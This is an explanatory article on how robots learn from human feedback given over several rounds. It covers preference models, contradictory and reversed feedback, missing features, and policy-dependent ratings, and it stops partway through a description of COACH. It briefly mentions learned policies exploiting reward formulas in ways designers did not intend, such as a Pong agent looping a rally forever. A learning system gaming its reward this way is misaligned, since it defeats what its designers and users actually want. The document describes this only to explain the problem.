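# Contradictory and corrective human feedback in iterative robot training

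## How does a robot learn from feedback given in rounds?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a machine through people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula called a reward function scores every action, and the machine learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. For many robot tasks, nobody knows how to write that formula. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of opening a door. If the reward arrives only once the door is open, the robot has almost nothing to learn from until then. A more detailed formula must combine the angle of the door, the distance to the handle and other relevant factors into one number, and robots often exploit such formulas in ways the designer did not intend. In RLHF, a person watches the robot and judges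 its behaviour, and a program works out a reward function from those judgments.

People usually judge a robot over several rounds because its behaviour keeps changing, and their later feedback may seem to conflict with what they said before. Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot arm asks it to close a drawer. The arm bangs the drawer shut, so in the second round she asks it to close the drawer more gently. In the third round she asks it to push from the right side, and in the fourth she tells it to leave the drawer open. The arm can satisfy the first three requests with one movement, but it cannot satisfy both the first and the fourth. The usual training methods still handle all four in the same way.

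### The training loop

At every moment the robot is in some state (the angles of its joints, the position of the drawer) and takes an action (a small movement). The policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training changes gradually. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions from one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The reward model is a second function, usually also a neural network, that takes a state and an action and outputs a score. A segment's total reward, R, is the sum of the scores over that segment.

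Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined these parts into a loop that much later work has kept:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the system records the trajectories.
2. The system picks pairs of segments and shows them to a person as short video clips. The person marks the better one, or calls them equal.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree as well as possible with the person's answers.
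4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward. The changed policy produces new trajectories, and the next round begins.

Their system ran the steps in parallel, so the robot did not have to wait while the person decided. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 answers brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward function. That result rests on only one run per task with human judges, and on two of the tasks the judge was one of the researchers. Still, people judged less than one per cent of the robot's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

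Collecting feedback in rounds lets people judge the new situations a robot reaches as its policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the answers at the start of training, the results were poor, because the changing policy reached situations that nobody had judged, where the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The same problem can affect robots, since an arm that has learned to reach the drawer will do things there that its first clips did not contain.

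Research with real participants is still small in scale. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people trained robots this way and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the person. Half had fewer than 25 participants. Several first trained the robot to a working policy, by trial and error in simulation or with synthetic feedback, then had people adjust it.

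### Kinds of feedback

The drawer's owner can give the robot feedback in several ways. Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of what the robot has just done, given as a number or a sign, such as three out of ten or a thumbs-down after the bang. A comparison is a judgment that one segment or trajectory is better than another. A correction changes what the robot is doing, as when she takes hold of the arm and slows it down. *OHP-RL* (2026) turns such an intervention into a preference for the person's action over the one the robot had proposed. She can also give feedback in words.

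Surveys classify feedback differently. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use "correction" only for an improved version that the person supplies after the movement and call a change made during it an "intervention". *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) counts comparisons as evaluative feedback.

Among the 20 studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, seven used comparisons and seven used ratings. The argument for comparisons is that people don't have to keep a steady rating scale in mind. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the simulated robot tasks, comparisons were also better training data than scores, even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because rewards vary so much in size that they are hard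 to predict.

Each comparison carries very little information. Hejna and Sadigh report that the method introduced in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated arm to open a drawer. A program answered those queries. A person taking three to five seconds per answer, as Christiano's contractors did, would have needed between 21 and 35 hours. Hejna and Sadigh cut the number of queries about twentyfold by first training the reward model on ten other tasks.

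Asking people only which of two clips is better can also be ambiguous, for example when one shows a faster arm and the other a safer one. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better clip on each. Their reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and gives a separate score for each one. Across four tasks on a real arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two in simulation, this did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or a single overall preference.

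In a virtual-reality experiment on how close a mobile robot should come to people, Coroiu and colleagues found that feedback people volunteered was a better indicator of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested.

### From comparisons to a reward

To get from "this clip is better" to a reward model, the program needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the rewards. Nearly all the methods here use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two segments, then

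P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 2 to clip A, in which the arm closes the drawer gently, and 1 to clip B, in which the arm slams it. The model then predicts that the owner will choose clip A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73 per cent. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The Elo system in chess also uses the gap between two ratings to predict who wins.

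The formula allows for mistakes and gives them a higher probability when the clips are close in value. But it doesn't account for inattention, which can cause errors even when the choice is easy. Christiano and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the 73 per cent to about 71 and caps all predictions at 95 per cent, however large the difference in reward.

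Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse: the answers are known and the rewards are not. The procedure searches for rewards that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as making the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ [ y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ].

The sum Σ runs over all recorded comparisons. If the person chose A, y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0; if she called the clips equal, both are one half. The loss adds up how surprising each answer was under the current reward model. If the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that she will choose the gentle clip, that choice adds 0.31 to the loss, and choosing the slam adds 1.31.

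Each answer also adjusts the rewards in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite answer. If the model gave an answer a probability of 73 per cent, that answer widens the gap between the two totals with a force of 0.27, and the opposite answer narrows it with a force of 0.73. Answers that the model already predicts well therefore change it little, and opposite answers about the same pair counteract each other. The fit depends only on differences in reward, so it does not set the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them.

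### All answers in one pool

The loss sums over every comparison the person has made. Christiano and colleagues fit the reward model to all the answers collected so far. Lee and colleagues add each new answer to one growing dataset, as do Torne and colleagues (2026), who retrain the reward model in every round on the preferences from all rounds. This assumes that one fixed reward function produced all the answers. The assumption is attractive because human time is expensive, and it lets an answer from the first round still help in the tenth.

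It also removes the order of the answers from the calculation. Each record in Lee and colleagues' dataset contains two segments and a verdict, but no date. Kaufmann and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as a product of probabilities, one per comparison, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. If the drawer's owner had started with "leave it open" and finished with "close it", but had given the same verdicts on the same clips, the best-fitting reward model would be the same, although what she wants now would be the opposite.

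In practice, the result may still depend somewhat on the order of the feedback if the program starts each round from the previous round's reward model. Hejna and Sadigh avoid this by resetting the reward model to its starting point after every feedback session and fitting it again to the whole pool, since the best fit shifts as answers arrive. A version that continued training the previous round's model generally did worse. Any such effect of order comes from the computation and does not show which answers the person still stands by. The timing of the questions can also skew the pool. Christiano and colleagues asked questions less often as training went on, at half the rate once training had run twice as long, so early stretches of training supplied more answers than later stretches of the same length.

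Torne and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by naming the aspect being compared, so a judgment about gentleness no longer conflicts with one about speed. They expect these aspects to change over the rounds, from coarse to fine, as the robot improves. However, two judgments about gentleness are still added together with no record of when each was given.

Most of the experiments could not have exposed a problem with assuming one fixed reward. In the benchmark tests of Lee and colleagues, a scripted teacher answered the queries by consulting the task's true reward, which never changes, so the assumption holds by construction. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies of new methods rely on simulated feedback. The human trainers in *PEBBLE* were its authors, who knew what behavior they wanted and used 200 answers to teach a simulated four-legged robot to wave a front leg. An ordinary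 owner and her robot adapt to each other, as Coroiu and colleagues point out, so the assumption is much less reliable in her case.

### Rescoring stored experience

The policy also learns from old data. Because robot time is expensive, many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the state that followed and the reward. These stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. After the first round, the buffer contains attempts that slammed the drawer and received high scores. After the feedback "more gently", the reward model would give those attempts lower scores, but the buffer still holds the old ones, so the policy would train on a mixture of outdated and current rewards.

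Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need far more of it. *PEBBLE* instead recomputes the reward of every entry in the buffer whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues tested this step separately on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 scripted answers and ten runs per variant, and it improved performance markedly. Hejna and Sadigh get the same effect by computing the reward only when the algorithm draws an entry for training.

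Rescoring updates the scores of the robot's stored attempts using the latest reward model, but it doesn't change the person's earlier answers. After the feedback "leave it open", a stored attempt that ends with a closed drawer can get a new score immediately. However, the first-round comparisons that favoured closed drawers stay in the pool at full weight, so the new score still partly depends on them.

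## When does new feedback contradict old feedback?

The drawer's owner asked the arm to close the drawer, close it more gently, push from the right, and finally leave it open. A learner must be able to tell these requests apart before it can treat them differently.

### Four relations between new and old feedback

In improvement feedback, a person asks the robot to do better on a requirement it already has. In a refinement, they add a preference about how to do the same task, compatible with the earlier ones. In a reversal, they rank two behaviours in the opposite order from earlier feedback, and in a task change, they give the robot a different goal.

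To check whether new feedback contradicts old feedback, we can call a trajectory acceptable if it satisfied the earlier feedback, then ask how the new feedback changes the set of acceptable trajectories. We devised this working test for this reference rather than taking it from a published study.

| Relation | Effect of the new feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | ranks trajectories within the set | "Close it more gently" |
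| Refinement | narrows the set | "Push from the right" |
| Reversal | reverses an order inside the set | "Push from the left after all" |
| Task change | moves outside the set | "Leave it open" |

After "close it", every trajectory that ends with the drawer shut is acceptable, including the one that slams it. "More gently" ranks the quiet closings above the loud ones. "From the right" removes only the closings from the left. "Leave it open" requires an outcome that was never in the acceptable set. None of her four requests is a reversal, so the table adds a fifth that is.

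That fifth request, "from the left after all", needs an extra rule. Once she has asked for closings from the right, a closing from the left is no longer acceptable, so the request falls outside the current set just as "leave it open" does. To distinguish the two, we can check them against the wider set from before the narrowing. That set includes closings from both sides, so the new request only reverses which side she prefers, but an open drawer is outside even the wider set. Feedback therefore counts as a task change only if it falls outside the set from every earlier round.

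The line between improvement and refinement is less clear because it depends on what the person originally meant. An owner who asks a robot to close a drawer "more gently" may be asking for more of what she already wanted, if she had assumed it wouldn't slam the drawer, or expressing a new preference, if she had never cared about noise. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) treat it as a new preference in *FLoRA*. They trained a real arm to close a drawer and then adapted it to close the drawer slowly. In a simulated version, they used 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing from the right over closing from the left. They call both changes "style adaptation", meaning that the robot adjusts to a preference and can still perform the original task. A program answered the comparisons in both experiments, so neither shows how people express such preferences.

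The uncertainty about that border matters little here, because in both cases some movement satisfies both the old feedback and the new, whereas no movement does after a reversal or a task change. But a single comparison does not show which case applies. For example, "right is better than left" is a refinement if the owner has never compared the sides before, but a reversal if she used to prefer the left.

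### When no reward fits all the answers

The reward model has to turn these judgments into scores, which requires a stricter definition of contradiction. A set of judgments is contradictory if no reward function the learner can represent satisfies all of them.

Many robot learners represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as its speed. A designer chooses the features in advance, and the robot learns only the weights. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the weights must give A the higher total. Only the differences between the two clips matter for this. Write d₁ for how much more A has of feature 1, and d₂ for how much more it has of feature 2. The weights w₁ and w₂ satisfy the answer if

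w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ > 0.

The answers contradict one another if no choice of weights makes this sum positive for all of them.

Suppose the arm's features are speed and gentleness, and the owner gives three answers:

- She prefers a clip that is faster by 1 and gentler by 1. The differences are (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ > 0.
- She prefers a clip that is slower by 1 and gentler by 0.5. The differences are (−1, 0.5), so −w₁ + 0.5w₂ > 0.
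- She prefers a clip that is equally fast and rougher by 1. The differences are (0, −1), so −w₂ > 0.

Any two of these answers are compatible, but no weights satisfy all three. Weights of (0, 1) satisfy the two answers in which she chose the gentler clip. Weights of (2, −1) satisfy the answers (1, 1) and (0, −1), and weights of (−1, −1) satisfy the answers (−1, 0.5) and (0, −1). Her choice of the rougher clip requires a negative weight on gentleness, which means her choice of the slower clip requires a negative weight on speed as well. But two negative weights cannot add up to the positive number that her choice of the faster, gentler clip requires. A program that only checked each new answer against each old one would miss the contradiction.

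A Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted to such data, with weights of about −0.12 for speed and 0.48 for gentleness. It gives each of the two choices of a gentler clip a probability of 59 per cent and the choice of the rougher clip 38 per cent, in effect treating the rougher choice as a probable mistake.

Now suppose a glass stood next to the drawer. In the pair where the owner chose the rougher clip, that clip also kept the arm one unit further from the glass, and in the other two pairs the distances were equal. If the robot has distance from the glass as a third feature, the differences in speed, gentleness and distance for the three answers become (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0.5, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Weights of 0 for speed, 1 for gentleness and 2 for distance satisfy all three answers, with weighted sums of 1, 0.5 and 1. The owner's answers are the same as before, so they were contradictory only for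 a learner that could not represent the glass.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in general terms. Each of a person's inputs may fit some hypothesis about what she wants, even though no single hypothesis fits them all. They warn that a robot can mistake this for slight noise in her behaviour, and that a richer set of hypotheses makes the mistake more likely. The robot then needs much more input before it becomes clear that no single hypothesis fits.

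A neural network could in principle give every trajectory its own score. Preferences would then contradict each other only if they formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, or A over B followed by B over A. Reversing a preference on the same pair is therefore a contradiction for any learner that scores trajectories with one fixed reward. But a network this flexible can also fit a wrong click by scoring the clip on some coincidental feature. As Marta and colleagues note, several reward functions can fit the same preferences, and a few hundred answers leave many wrong ones possible.

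### What the fit does with a reversal

Let A be a closing from the right and B a closing from the left, and suppose the owner has compared them many times, choosing A in n answers and B in m. Write Δ for the fitted difference in reward, R(A) − R(B). These answers contribute

n · ln(1 + exp(−Δ)) + m · ln(1 + exp(Δ))

to the loss. The sum is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals the share of answers for A, which is n / (n + m). That happens at

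Δ = ln(n/m).

Say she chose A nine times in the early rounds, then changed her mind and chose B three times. The fitted difference is ln(9/3), or 1.10, and the model still gives A a 75 per cent chance, although she would now choose B every time. A policy that maximises the reward keeps pushing the drawer from the right in every attempt, rather than closing it from the left in a quarter of them, because any lead for A is enough. The difference reaches zero once she has chosen B nine times in total, and the tenth choice puts B ahead by 0.11. She would have to choose B 27 times in total before the model gave it a 75 per cent chance.

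So the more carefully someone has taught the robot, the longer it takes to register a change of mind. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10 per cent of answers are random. With that allowance, the same twelve answers give a slightly larger gap of 1.25, because the formula counts some of the three new answers as random. In practice the owner rarely sees the same two clips twice, and the network generalises each answer to similar clips, so the count is not exact, but the effect is in the same direction.

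Pooling still counts every answer she gave before changing her mind as a full vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this for "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a person's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The date of an answer is hidden context whenever the record leaves it out. If hidden context affects the answers, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins on average against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each option any score. Their experiments used synthetic data and chatbots, but the proof does not depend on what the options are.

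With two options, the Borda count gives the same result as a simple majority, but with more it can rank an old favourite first even when most answers favour a new one. Suppose the owner used to like a slow closing best, then a very slow one, then a brisk one. Now she likes the brisk one best, then the slow, then the very slow. For each pair of closings, the pool holds 40 old answers and 60 new ones. Brisk beats both slow and very slow by 60 to 40, so it wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average. Slow wins 40 of its 100 comparisons with brisk and all 100 with very slow, so its average is 70 per cent. The fit therefore ranks the slow closing first, although the owner now prefers the brisk one and most of her answers comparing the two favour it.

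### What can lie behind an apparent contradiction

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace hidden context to circumstances that the learner does not observe, to several objectives mixed in one dataset, to differences between people and to noisy decisions. For a robot and the people who train it, six causes are worth separating:

- Error. The owner clicks on the wrong clip, or looks away at the moment of the bang. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) imitates such faults with scripted teachers that sometimes flip a verdict, skip a clip or give too much weight to its final moments. Some learners try to filter out the wrong answers.
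- Unseen context. She wants silence while the baby sleeps and speed at other times, and the robot's record of the scene does not include the baby.
- A missing feature. The robot can see the glass, but its reward function has no term for it.
- Relative judgment. She compares each action with what the arm usually does at the time, so the same movement can earn praise in the first week and criticism in the fourth.
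- A changed mind. She used to prefer the right side and now prefers the left.
- Different people. Her partner answers some of the questions, and the system stores all the answers under one name.

How a learner should treat old answers depends on the cause of the contradiction. It should discard an error, whether old or new. If the baby or the partner explains the difference, both answers remain valid, each for its own situation, and the learner has to identify which situation applies. If a feature is missing, both are valid at once. The old answer is out of date only if the person has changed their mind.

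A learner also benefits from responding quickly when a person changes their mind, if it can recognise the change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent corrects itself at the first error after each change, its number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes. By contrast, the owner with nine old answers in the pool had to give ten new ones before the fitted model put her new choice ahead. But the proof assumes that the feedback identifies the right action with certainty. If some answers are wrong clicks, a learner that responded this quickly to every surprising answer would follow those too.

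New feedback can contradict old feedback for several reasons at once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a paper on language models, starts from the observation that preferences differ between people and change over time. When feedback is pooled without names or dates, these two causes are indistinguishable.

### A feature the robot lacks

A robot with a missing feature can get worse as its teacher gives it more feedback. Mehta and Losey (2022; journal version August 2024) showed this in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, using a real Franka arm and 500 simulated people. Three features mattered in the task: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person had different random weights for these features, and provided one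 demonstration before answering ten questions about which of two trajectories was better. The answers followed the person's weights, with some noise.

Mehta and Losey compared their own method with DemPref, an existing method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and updates its belief about the weights after each answer. Their method has no built-in features and trains three small neural networks to score states. They measured how far the true reward of the learned trajectory fell short of the best possible reward.

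When DemPref had all three features, it beat the neural networks. The researchers then removed each feature in turn, keeping the other two, and averaged the results. DemPref's trajectories got worse with more answers, and after the tenth it was clearly behind the networks. This happened because it attributed every answer to the two remaining features. If a simulated person chose a trajectory because it stayed away from the ball, and that trajectory also ran higher above the table, DemPref learned to favor height.

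The simulated people's weights, and so their preferences, stayed fixed throughout, and their only errors came from slight noise in their choices. The decline therefore came from the learner. The evidence is limited to one feature-based method, tested on simulated people by the designers of a competing method. Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 real participants, but every learner in it started without features, so it does not show whether real answers would mislead a two-feature learner to the same extent.

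A similar problem appeared when simulated people taught another robot arm through corrections. A learner that modeled only the distance to the goal treated every push as information about that distance, even when the push was meant to keep a cup upright. The neural networks ended closer to the ideal trajectory than this learner did in the cup task and in a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop. In a task where the arm had to stay near the table, the difference was not statistically significant.

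Corrections can mislead a robot even if it has all the right features. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a single push changes many features at once. If the owner moves the arm away from the glass, she also changes its height, its speed and its angle to the drawer, and her next push may change some of these back. They propose also letting her move the objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so that the object she moved is the only possible reason for the edit.

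More data of the same kind is a poor remedy for a missing feature, as DemPref's decline shows. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains an input, so that it can detect inputs it can't explain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such a diagnosis to choose the next comparison. This makes the robot responsible for resolving the gap, whereas asking for more demonstrations would leave that to the person.

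### Summed reward or regret?

Even with the right features, a learner can misinterpret sound answers if it uses the wrong model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people pay more attention to whether the robot is making good decisions. They propose a model based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

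To define it, let V(s) be the most reward the robot can still collect from state s if it acts perfectly from then on. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the segment + V(end)).

A segment with only the best possible actions has zero regret, and every mistake increases the regret. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B, using negative regret in place of total reward.

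Suppose the arm loses one point for every second that the drawer stays open, and could shut it in five seconds. In one two-second clip it moves towards the drawer, and in another it moves away. The arm loses 2 points in both clips, so the summed-reward formula gives each a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. But the first clip ends with the arm three seconds from shutting the drawer, and the second ends with it seven seconds away. Their regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret formula gives the first clip a 98 per cent probability of being preferred.

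Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car drives smoothly towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car swerves away from the wall and only scrapes it. The smooth drive has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would probably choose the swerve. The same viewer might later see two cars that both end up safe and prefer the one without a scrape. If the learner's reward function scores only scrapes, choosing the swerve requires a positive weight on scraping and choosing the clean drive requires a negative one, so the learner faces a contradiction even though the viewer has been consistent.

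To find out how people choose, the researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with no robot involved. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each step. After removing people who misunderstood the task or were too inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. On answers not used to fit the models, the average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave a typical answer a probability of about 57 per cent, and the summed-reward model about 54. The improvement is real but small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. The difference between the models had a clearer effect on learning. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often when the sets of answers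 were small, while both models produced it when the sets were large.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less plausible when people have little expertise, and the owner of a new robot arm may have no idea what its best movement would be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model that fits such an owner better, in which people add the reward in the clip to the value they expect from the state where it ends. Their expectation can be wrong, and it can change. If the owner learns that the arm recovers easily from an awkward position, she may start to accept clips that she used to reject, even though she still wants the same things from the arm. *SP3O* (2026) places its own model between summed reward and regret, so the question of which model best describes people's feedback remained open in August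 2026.

The way a system asks for feedback also affects which of these standards people apply. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 124 participants compared paths in the delivery game. Some saw each path's total reward, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. They weren't told to use these numbers, but their answers moved towards the measure they saw. Training people to apply one of the measures also moved their answers towards it, but when they switched to a different game, only the training on total reward still had an effect, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out. Rewording the question worked in some settings but not in others. If a designer changes the interface between two rounds, people's feedback could therefore appear to reverse even though their wishes have stayed the same.

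Showing whole attempts can reduce the problem. Knox and colleagues point out that the two formulas agree if both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites their findings to justify comparing full trajectories, since simulated answers that use summed reward over short segments do not match human judgments. However, comparing whole attempts gives less information about which part of the movement was good. If the owner prefers one complete closing to another, the learner still has to work out whether she liked the approach, the push or the quiet end.

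## Why do people praise an action at first and criticise it later?

In the first week, a robot arm slams a drawer almost every time, so its owner gives it a thumbs-up when it once closes the drawer with only a thud. By the fourth week, the arm usually closes the drawer quietly, and she gives the same thud a thumbs-down. In both weeks she likes a quiet close best, then a thud, then a slam, but she rates the thud against how the arm usually closes the drawer. A reward model that must give the thud a single score cannot match both ratings.

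The trainer's feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that she judges an action against the robot's current behaviour rather than on a fixed scale. Improvement feedback easily takes this form because "better" implies a comparison. If she compares each action with the robot's latest attempts, her standard rises as the robot learns.

### The virtual dog

Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on. The trainers may have raised their standards, or they may have been tired. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, therefore looked at whether people switch from praise to criticism, which tiredness would not explain.

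Researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing the green squares. They told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of each behaviour. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

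After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. The labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. Each dog walked to the yellow square three times, and the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance, so the ratings had no effect on it. In the first two episodes the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third it was always alright. All three groups therefore rated the same first step of the third episode, a move left that began the detour. If people judged actions on a fixed scale, the three groups' ratings of that step should have been about equal.

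| Dog in the first two episodes | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the others tended to criticise it. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two at the 1 per cent significance level, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that this group's ratings were above zero is weaker. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, but would not have been in a two-sided test. The group's median rating was 24 but its mean was only 9.8, so the lower half of its ratings must have averaged below zero, and many people in the group did not praise the step.

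The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly from each other, which fits poorly with the idea that people rate only the change. If they did, the dog that repeated its usual step should have scored around zero, but it got −18.3. The dog that fell from good to alright should have received the harshest ratings, but its mean was milder than that. Participants apparently rated both how the dog's behaviour had changed and how well it followed the instructions, which asked for the fastest route.

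The design leaves some doubt about the cause. Participants had been told how good their dog was, so the label alone could have shaped their ratings, whatever they saw in the first two episodes. The dog also ignored all feedback, so someone with an alright dog, who had already watched it take the same wrong step twice, perhaps after criticising it, may have been punishing it for not listening. Each person belonged to only one group, so the change from praise to criticism is inferred from the difference between groups rather than observed in any one person. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part.

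### The advantage

A standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage, expresses "better than what you usually do" as a number. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Let π(s, a) be the probability that this policy chooses a in state s. The value of the state is the average over all actions, weighted by those probabilities:

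V(s) = Σ π(s, a) · Q(s, a).

The advantage of an action is its own value minus that average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In Knox and colleagues' model of preferences, regret compares the robot's behaviour with the best it could do, which stays the same throughout training. The advantage instead compares that behaviour with what the robot currently does, which changes as it learns.

Suppose the owner's arm has three ways to close the drawer. A slam is worth 0, a thud 6 and a quiet closing 10, and the choice doesn't affect what the arm does afterwards. At each stage of training, the arm picks its usual action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent.

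| The arm usually | V | Advantage of a slam | Advantage of a thud | Advantage of a quiet closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slams | 0.8 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| thuds | 5.9 | −5.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| closes quietly | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | 0.7 |

For the first row, V is 0.9 · 0 + 0.05 · 6 + 0.05 · 10 = 0.8, so a thud has an advantage of 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. In the last row V has risen to 9.3, and the same thud has an advantage of −3.3. This change of sign doesn't depend on the exact numbers, as MacGlashan and colleagues show with three actions of increasing value. When the robot almost always chooses the worst action, V is close to that action's value and below the middle action's. As the robot chooses the best action more often, V rises towards the best action's value. Once V passes the middle action's value, praise for the middle action turns into criticism.

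The table also shows three techniques that animal trainers learn deliberately. In policy shaping, the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is still an improvement and punishes it once the animal can do better, as happens with the thud. With diminishing returns, the trainer gradually reduces praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. The advantage of a quiet closing falls from 9.2 to 4.1 and then to 0.7. With differential feedback, the trainer reacts more strongly to larger improvements. While the arm still slams, a quiet closing earns 9.2 and a thud earns 5.2.

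MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a learner should be able to benefit from all three kinds of feedback. Diminishing returns lets the trainer stop praising what already works, which saves effort and removes the need to separate training from use. Differential feedback shows which changes matter most. Policy shaping gives the learner a direction even when it is still far from the behaviour the trainer wants and unlikely to find it by chance.

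Once the policy is as good as possible, no action has a positive advantage. A perfectly trained arm would get no praise for doing well, only criticism for mistakes. If a program counted praise as reward, the arm would seem to receive less reward as it improved.

In every row of the table, the quiet closing is 4 points above the thud, and the thud is 6 points above the slam. These gaps stay constant because V, the part that changes, is the same for all actions in a state and cancels out when one advantage is subtracted from another. The owner therefore ranks the actions in the same order even as her ratings drift.

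### A target or a push

Learning methods differ in how they use a rating. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s, treats it as a measurement of a fixed quantity. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give its usual form. If H(s, a) is the person's rating and Ĥ(s, a) the program's prediction, the program minimises

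Σ [ Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a) ]²

over all the ratings so far, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER doesn't add up predicted ratings over future steps, because it assumes that the person has already taken the consequences of the action into account. But it also assumes that the person's scale stays put. If the thud is rated 5.2 in the first week and −3.3 in the fourth, the best single prediction is their average, 0.95.

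MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that behaves like an advantage. COACH does not predict ratings. It uses each one to push the policy directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, f for the rating and α for a small step size, the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

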